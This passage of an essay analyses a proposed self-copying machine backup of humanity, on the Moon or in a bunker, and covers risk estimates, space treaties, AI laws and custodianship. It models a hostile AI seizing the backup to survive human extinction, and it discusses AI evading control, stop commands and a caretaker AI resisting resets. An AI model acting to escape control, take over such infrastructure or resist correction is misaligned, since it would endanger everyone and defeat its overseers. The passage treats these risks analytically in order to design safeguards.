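The second row uses Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. The third uses a study, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, that inferred from the long survival of early humans and their relatives that the natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even the resulting limit on added risk is on the high side, because it assumes that the machines would survive every natural disaster. If a future with only machines has no value and the backup can't restore people, $v$ is zero and no added risk is acceptable.

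Carelessness alone could use up the allowance in the starting example. If the overall risk of extinction this century were 10%, an increase to 10.05% would add 1 in 2,000. The experiments on cooling the Earth can't rule out such a change, which could easily be too small for them to detect.

The added risk from hostile AI can be broken down as

$$q_{\text{AI}}=h\times d\times s\times w$$

where $h$ is the chance that an AI appears that would kill everyone if it could survive doing so, and $d$ is the chance that only its dependence on people would hold it back. The other terms are the chance $s$ that it could take over the backup and the chance $w$ that the backup could then keep it running. If $h$ and $d$ are each 10%, $s$ is 50% and $w$ is 10%, the added risk is 1 in 2,000. This is exactly the limit in the starting example, so a small change in any of these guesses would reverse the answer.

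Better machines would not necessarily help. They would be more likely to restore people, which raises $b$, but also more useful to a hostile AI, which raises $w$. If $b$ and $w$ were always equal, the quality of the machines would not affect whether the backup passed. However, $w$ is probably higher, because an AI needs power and spare parts but not artificial wombs, nurseries or a habitable climate. If $w$ were 40% while $b$ was still 10%, the added risk would be 1 in 500, four times the limit.

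The answer therefore depends most on $q$. Even if Ord's high estimate for pandemics were right, the backup always worked and the result were as good as survival, the benefit would be only 1 in 30. If a hostile AI had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing, and the backup was all it needed and easy to seize, the harm would be three times as large.

Builders could lower $s$ by leaving out data links and computers powerful enough to run an advanced AI, though this would make the backup less able to solve problems by itself. The value of $d$ depends largely on timing. It would be highest if the backup were the first industry able to run without people. If companies had already built such an industry, $d$ would be close to zero, and the backup's builders could concentrate on the frozen embryos, the artificial wombs and the trigger.

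## Who could authorise such machines and answer for them?

No legislature has written a law for machine backups, but a builder would still need permission. Treaties make governments responsible for what their companies do in space. On Earth, builders would face national law and some new AI rules, most of which assume that people will be around while the machines run.

### Permission to build on the Moon

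The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law for a lunar seed factory. A United Nations (2002) collection prints it with four later treaties that fill in the details. Article VI of the 1967 treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. A company would therefore need a government's permission to land a factory, and that government would have to supervise the factory afterwards. The treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state, so a company with offices in several countries might look for the least demanding one.

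Article II of the Outer Space Treaty stops any state from claiming part of the Moon as its territory, even by occupying it. Article IV bans military bases, fortifications and weapons tests there. The builders could bury the factory to protect it from radiation, but they couldn't defend it as a military site.

If the factory did harm, Article VII would hold liable the state that launched it, any state that procured the launch, and the state whose territory or facility the rocket left from. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was careless. If a capsule returning from the factory fell on a foreign town, the victims' government would only have to show whose capsule it was. For damage in space, the claimant must also prove fault by the launching state or by "persons for whom it is responsible".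 An AI is not a legal person, so if the factory's excavator crushed another country's rover, that country would have to trace the error to a designer, an operator or a government that had failed to supervise.

The convention defines damage as harm to people or property, which leaves out the Moon itself. A factory could dig up a scientifically important crater without owing anyone compensation. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty gives the crater some protection. It requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" and to consult others before any activity that could seriously interfere with theirs. A plan to grow from 100 tonnes to thousands would probably require consultation, but the other states could not veto it.

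COSPAR, an international committee on space research, turns the rule on contamination into practical guidelines. Its policy is not a treaty, although ESA's *New Restructured COSPAR Policy on Planetary Protection Recently Published* notes that an earlier revision added more references to Articles VI and IX. For most landings on the Moon, COSPAR (2021) recommends only a list of the organic products that the engines might release. Missions to the poles or to permanently shadowed regions belong to a separate category. A polar site might well suit a backup because of its ice and sunlight, and the backup's cargo could include embryos, gut bacteria and seeds.

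An inventory made at launch would soon be out of date if the factory began making its own plastics. The guidelines also change. COSPAR (2026) describes a new category for icy worlds, which would matter for machines searching for water beyond the Moon. A factory that worked alone for centuries would keep following the version its builders had loaded.

### Supervision when the supervisors are dead

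Before a catastrophe, a government could supervise a lunar factory much as it supervises a satellite. It could require regular reports, inspect the software before launch and keep the power to shut the machines down.

A catastrophe that destroyed some governments and spared others would be harder to handle. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. A state usually continues to exist in law after its government collapses, so the factory would legally remain under the control of a country that could no longer send it orders. The surviving countries would have no clear right to take over.

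The Registration Convention of 1975 offers a partial solution. States that launch an object together must choose one of them to register it, and they can agree among themselves on jurisdiction and control. Their agreement could include a line of succession, so that if the first state stopped answering for a year, the second would take command, and then the third. The drawback is that each state in a joint launch can be liable for the whole of any damage.

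After extinction there would be no states to supervise the machines. On a strict reading of Article VI, a government can't authorise an activity that it knows it will one day be unable to supervise. On a more permissive reading, the duty to supervise lasts only as long as there are states to carry it out, so extinction wouldn't put any state in breach. The text sets no time limit and supports either reading. The permissive one seems more natural, because the treaty protects states and their people, and neither would exist after extinction.

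But the permissive reading covers only a real extinction. If the machines activated by mistake and ignored human orders, the responsible state would be in breach immediately. The builders could avoid this by making the backup accept a valid order to stop at any time, however strong its evidence that everyone had died. This would also let restored people stop it if they wanted to.

The existing treaties would give little protection to children born from a faulty artificial womb. Only a state can bring a claim under the Liability Convention, usually within a year of the damage. These children would have no state to bring a claim for them, and no government would be left to pay it.

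### Who answers for copies made in space?

The treaties' rules on liability and registration apply to launched objects. A copy built on the Moon from lunar metal was never launched, so it may not have a launching state.

The Liability Convention counts the component parts of a space object as space objects too. If a copy contains chips from Earth, a claimant could argue that the convention covers it because somebody launched its chips. This argument is fairly strong for Borgue and Hein's asteroid probe, which takes about 30% of each copy from its stores. A copy's legal connection to the people who sent the factory would weaken as closure increased, because the factory would make more of the parts itself. A copy with full closure would contain nothing from Earth.

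Article VI is a firmer basis for holding somebody responsible because it covers activities, whatever objects they involve. A state that authorised a self-copying factory presumably authorised the copying. Under Article VIII, being in space doesn't change who owns an object, including one "constructed on a celestial body". The owner of the first factory would therefore have a good claim to its descendants, and would find it hard to deny owning one that caused trouble.

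A state could also arguably be strictly liable if a copy sent something back to Earth. The term "launching state" covers any state from whose "facility" a space object is launched. If a factory on the Moon counts as a state's facility, that state would be liable for a capsule launched from it, even if machines had made every part of the capsule there. No court or claims commission has had to decide this.

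Other countries might not know how many copies existed. States must register objects launched into Earth orbit or beyond, so a copy that was built on the Moon and stayed there would not have to be registered. Without a new treaty, a government could agree to number every copy and report the total each year, because states can volunteer extra information. It could also accept responsibility for every later generation as a condition of the first factory's licence, which would not need a new treaty either.

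The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to what a backup would need. Its members may use only as much land as a station requires, and must report every year whether the station is still in use and whether its purpose has changed. They must notify the UN, in advance if feasible, of any radioactive materials they place on the Moon, which would include a nuclear battery. They have also promised to set up an international regime for lunar resources when mining is about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, so the agreement would not bind the countries most likely to build a backup.

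### A bunker on Earth

Space law would not apply to a backup in a bunker. The builders would need planning permission, and probably licences for any nuclear power source and for the embryos. In the UK, for example, people can store embryos for up to 55 years but have to renew their consent every ten years, so storing an embryo until the year 2500 would need a different legal basis.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines AI broadly enough to cover the backup's controller. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to run power grids or choose job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. A backup could meet this rule in its first years, but after human extinction nobody would be left to oversee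 it or stop it, even if the stop button still worked.

The EU AI Act might not cover a dormant backup. It applies when somebody places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there, which means supplying it for first use. The maintenance robots and the trigger would be in use from the first day, but the builders could argue that the main controller would not enter service until everyone was dead. They could also point out that a private factory in a bunker matches few of the uses on the Act's high-risk list. A government could avoid the Act by running the project purely for defence or national security, because the Act exempts AI systems used only for those purposes.

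Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Companies that supply the most powerful models in the EU have to assess and reduce their serious risks. The company that supplied the backup's AI model would therefore have duties under the Act, but the company that built the factory around it might have none.

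California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also concentrates on developers, covering those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. One of those risks is a model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A backup that started by mistake might do that much harm while following its instructions, without evading anyone's control. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at developers of frontier models, so a company that bought a finished model and put it in a bunker could fall outside both laws.

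The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are narrower. Their working definition covers, roughly, weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Factories and nurseries aren't weapons, so any resulting treaty would leave out most of a backup, but it would cover armed robots guarding the entrance. A sealed site might have good reasons to keep out thieves, but a guard that couldn't tell a thief from a starving survivor would be the worst part of the site to leave unsupervised, so the simplest solution is to have no weapons.

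### Proposed bans on self-copying AI

Proposals to ban autonomous replication come closest to banning a backup outright. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

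The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call didn't specify the red lines, but its supporting material gave examples, including a ban on systems able to replicate or greatly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization".

The difference in wording matters for a backup. People could authorise copying in advance, perhaps with a limit on the number of machines, and this might satisfy the 2025 example. But they couldn't assist with copying after they were dead, so a backup would break the Beijing rule even if they had carefully approved it. Both rules also concern what a system is able to do, so a dormant factory could break them as soon as it was finished, even if it had never made a copy.

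Neither document has legal force, because the people who signed them were only advising governments and developers. They were worried mainly about AI escaping the control of living people, and did not discuss a system meant for use after extinction. If governments turned the idea into law, they would have to decide whether to allow an exception for a backup. An exception would be risky, because anyone who wanted a self-copying industry for another purpose could call it a backup.

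### Decisions that need an owner

Somebody has to choose which records the backup holds and, if an AI runs it, the values the AI acts on. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* cites as a warning the Golden Records on the two Voyager spacecraft, whose makers had to decide how to represent everyone on Earth. It recommends involving social scientists and collecting what databases leave out, including unwritten technical methods and the knowledge of underrepresented groups. It also recommends including an honest account of conflicts and neglected risks, so that a later civilisation can avoid them. A government choosing the contents alone might be tempted to leave out its own mistakes.

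The values matter more than the records, because a controller would act on them. Reser writes that "Humanity is merely the bathwater; our progress is the baby." He would still have the Ark bring people back, but a machine built with his priorities might put its research first if land or spare parts ran short. Someone who wanted the backup mainly to restore people would have it put them first. The builders can store every country's books side by side, but one controller can't follow two conflicting orders about how to use the last working chips. They would have to settle such questions openly before launch and record who had agreed to the answer.

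The people who can start a backup should be different from those who can stop it. Suppose five custodians in different countries hold the keys, and each has a 30% chance of being out of contact during a crisis. If three must agree to cancel a false activation, there is an 84% chance that enough can be reached. If any one can cancel it alone, the chance is 99.8%. These figures assume that custodians lose contact independently, but a world war could easily cut off all five.

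If each custodian had the power to cancel the backup, one traitor or coerced official could disable it for good. A sensible compromise would let any one custodian pause it for a year but require three to shut it down permanently. Ordinary survivors should also be able to pause it, because the custodians might be dead.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty already opens stations and equipment on the Moon to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. A bunker on Earth would need a separate inspection agreement. Inspectors would have to check for hidden data links, count the stored controller chips and test the stop command.

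They should also look for gradual changes in the AI. Reser suggests audits for signs that a system is becoming more like a continuous, possibly conscious self, such as unprompted references to itself, lasting preferences and resistance to being reset. He proposes these audits for ethical reasons, but a caretaker that resisted a reset would be a safety problem whether or not it was conscious.

A backup needs money for as long as people exist, though it may never do anything visible. If upkeep costs $20 million a year and investments earn 2% a year after inflation, the builders would need an endowment of about $1 billion. A government could pay from its annual budget instead, but the backup would be easy to cut.

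The organisation, as well as the money, has to last. If a custodian has a 1% chance of closing in any year, its chance of lasting a century is 37%, and its chance of lasting three is 5%. With three independent custodians, the chance that at least one lasts a century rises to about 75%, but the chance that at least one lasts three centuries is only 14%. Surviving custodians would therefore have to replace those that close, just as the machines would have to replace failed copies.

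### What the Svalbard vault got right

The Svalbard seed vault is the most successful precedent for keeping a backup on behalf of many countries. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, gives the vault as an example of deliberate preparation for recovery and reports that it holds more than a million seed samples from nearly every country.

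The vault's deposit rules help to explain why so many countries trust it. Norway owns the building, but each gene bank still owns the seeds it sends. Storage is free, the boxes stay sealed, and only the depositor can ask for them back. In 2015 a research centre withdrew some of its seeds after losing access to its gene bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war. It grew them elsewhere and later sent fresh seeds to the vault.

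A machine backup could work partly the same way. Countries, universities and families could deposit records or embryos under their own conditions and withdraw them later. One country could provide the site without owning everything stored there.

The seed vault's rules would fail after extinction, when no depositor would be left to ask for a box. The backup would have to open the boxes itself, so depositors would need to decide in advance what it could do with the contents. Norway can store seeds for two hostile countries without taking sides because the vault does nothing with them. But a factory that could mine, build and copy itself would be useful to whoever controlled it, so the depositors would want a say in running it.

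### Who should hold it?

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who would answer for damage in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Can start quickly | May go bankrupt, or use the factory for profit | The states that launched or authorised it |
| One state | Has money and legal authority | Rivals may treat the backup as a military asset | That state, plus any other launching state |
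| International custodian | Shares the cost and control | Slow, and open to deadlock | The organisation first, then its members |
| Prohibition | Avoids the added risk from a backup | Hard to enforce, and leaves no backup | Whoever broke the ban, if anyone could identify them |

A private owner would have the strongest reason to use the machines before any catastrophe. A self-copying factory could be very valuable, and a company in financial trouble could sell it to a buyer with other plans for it. A government would still be responsible for machines on the Moon under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but if they were kept in a bunker on Earth, the public might have only the company's promises to rely on.

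One state could provide stable funding and a clear chain of command, but it could also change the controller's values after an election or a coup, and it can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. Other governments might suspect that a deep bunker full of robots was intended for war. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* suggests that a shared international project could be less vulnerable in a conflict between great powers. This argument is stronger for a factory than for an archive, because an enemy would have much more reason to attack a factory.

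The Liability Convention already has rules that would apply to an international custodian. An organisation can accept the convention's duties if most of its members belong to both the convention and the Outer Space Treaty. Victims must claim from the organisation first, and can turn to its members if it hasn't paid an agreed sum within six months. The custodian would also need a default for when its members can't agree on whether to renew the backup's authority. The safest would be to disarm the trigger and leave the stored material intact.

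A ban could be limited to systems that combine a capable AI, high closure and the ability to run without people. It would not have to cover archives or frozen embryos, because these can't copy themselves. Inspectors could watch for large deliveries of machine tools and for sites that generated far more power than their stated purpose required. They would have trouble with ordinary industry, though, because a company that automated its last few jobs could end up with a banned system without intending to build a backup.

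If people decide to allow a working factory, an international custodian looks like the best of the four options. The custodian should control the trigger and the chip store, and leave the site and daily maintenance to a host state. Svalbard's simpler arrangement would probably be enough for a store of embryos and records that does nothing by itself.

### Could someone build it in secret?

Reser remarks that the project "could be done in secrecy" and would still work if humanity died out. This is right as engineering, because a backup for extinction can work without anyone knowing about it. Secrecy would also make the backup harder for thieves or a hostile AI to find, and people couldn't become careless because of a backup they had never heard of.

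But a secret backup would be much more dangerous while people were alive. If it started by mistake, nobody outside the project would know how to stop it. Survivors of a collapse might live near a store of tools and medicine without finding it, and *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* lists this as a weakness of backups hidden in remote places on Earth. A government that discovered robots building more robots underground could reasonably conclude that a rival state or a hostile AI was preparing an attack, and bomb the site.

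On the Moon, secrecy would also conflict with the treaties. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree to tell the UN, scientists and the public about the nature and location of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". That wording allows some confidentiality, but hardly enough to conceal a 100-tonne factory. The Registration Convention also requires a launching state to give a space object's general function, so a state would be lying if it described a self-copying factory as a scientific instrument.

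Secrecy also fits poorly with Reser's own politics. Elsewhere in the same collection, he argues that no company should own human-level AI and that somebody should hold it in trust for the public. The public could hardly act as the beneficiary of a trust it didn't know existed. He also notes that no UN-backed programme exists for continuing civilisation after extinction, and thinks an institution with enough money could have a working prototype in about ten years.

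The builders could publish the backup's purpose, its location, the rules for starting it and the way to pause it, but they should keep the access codes and the design of the locks private. They should also let outside experts try to break those locks, because an attacker could have centuries to find a hidden weakness.
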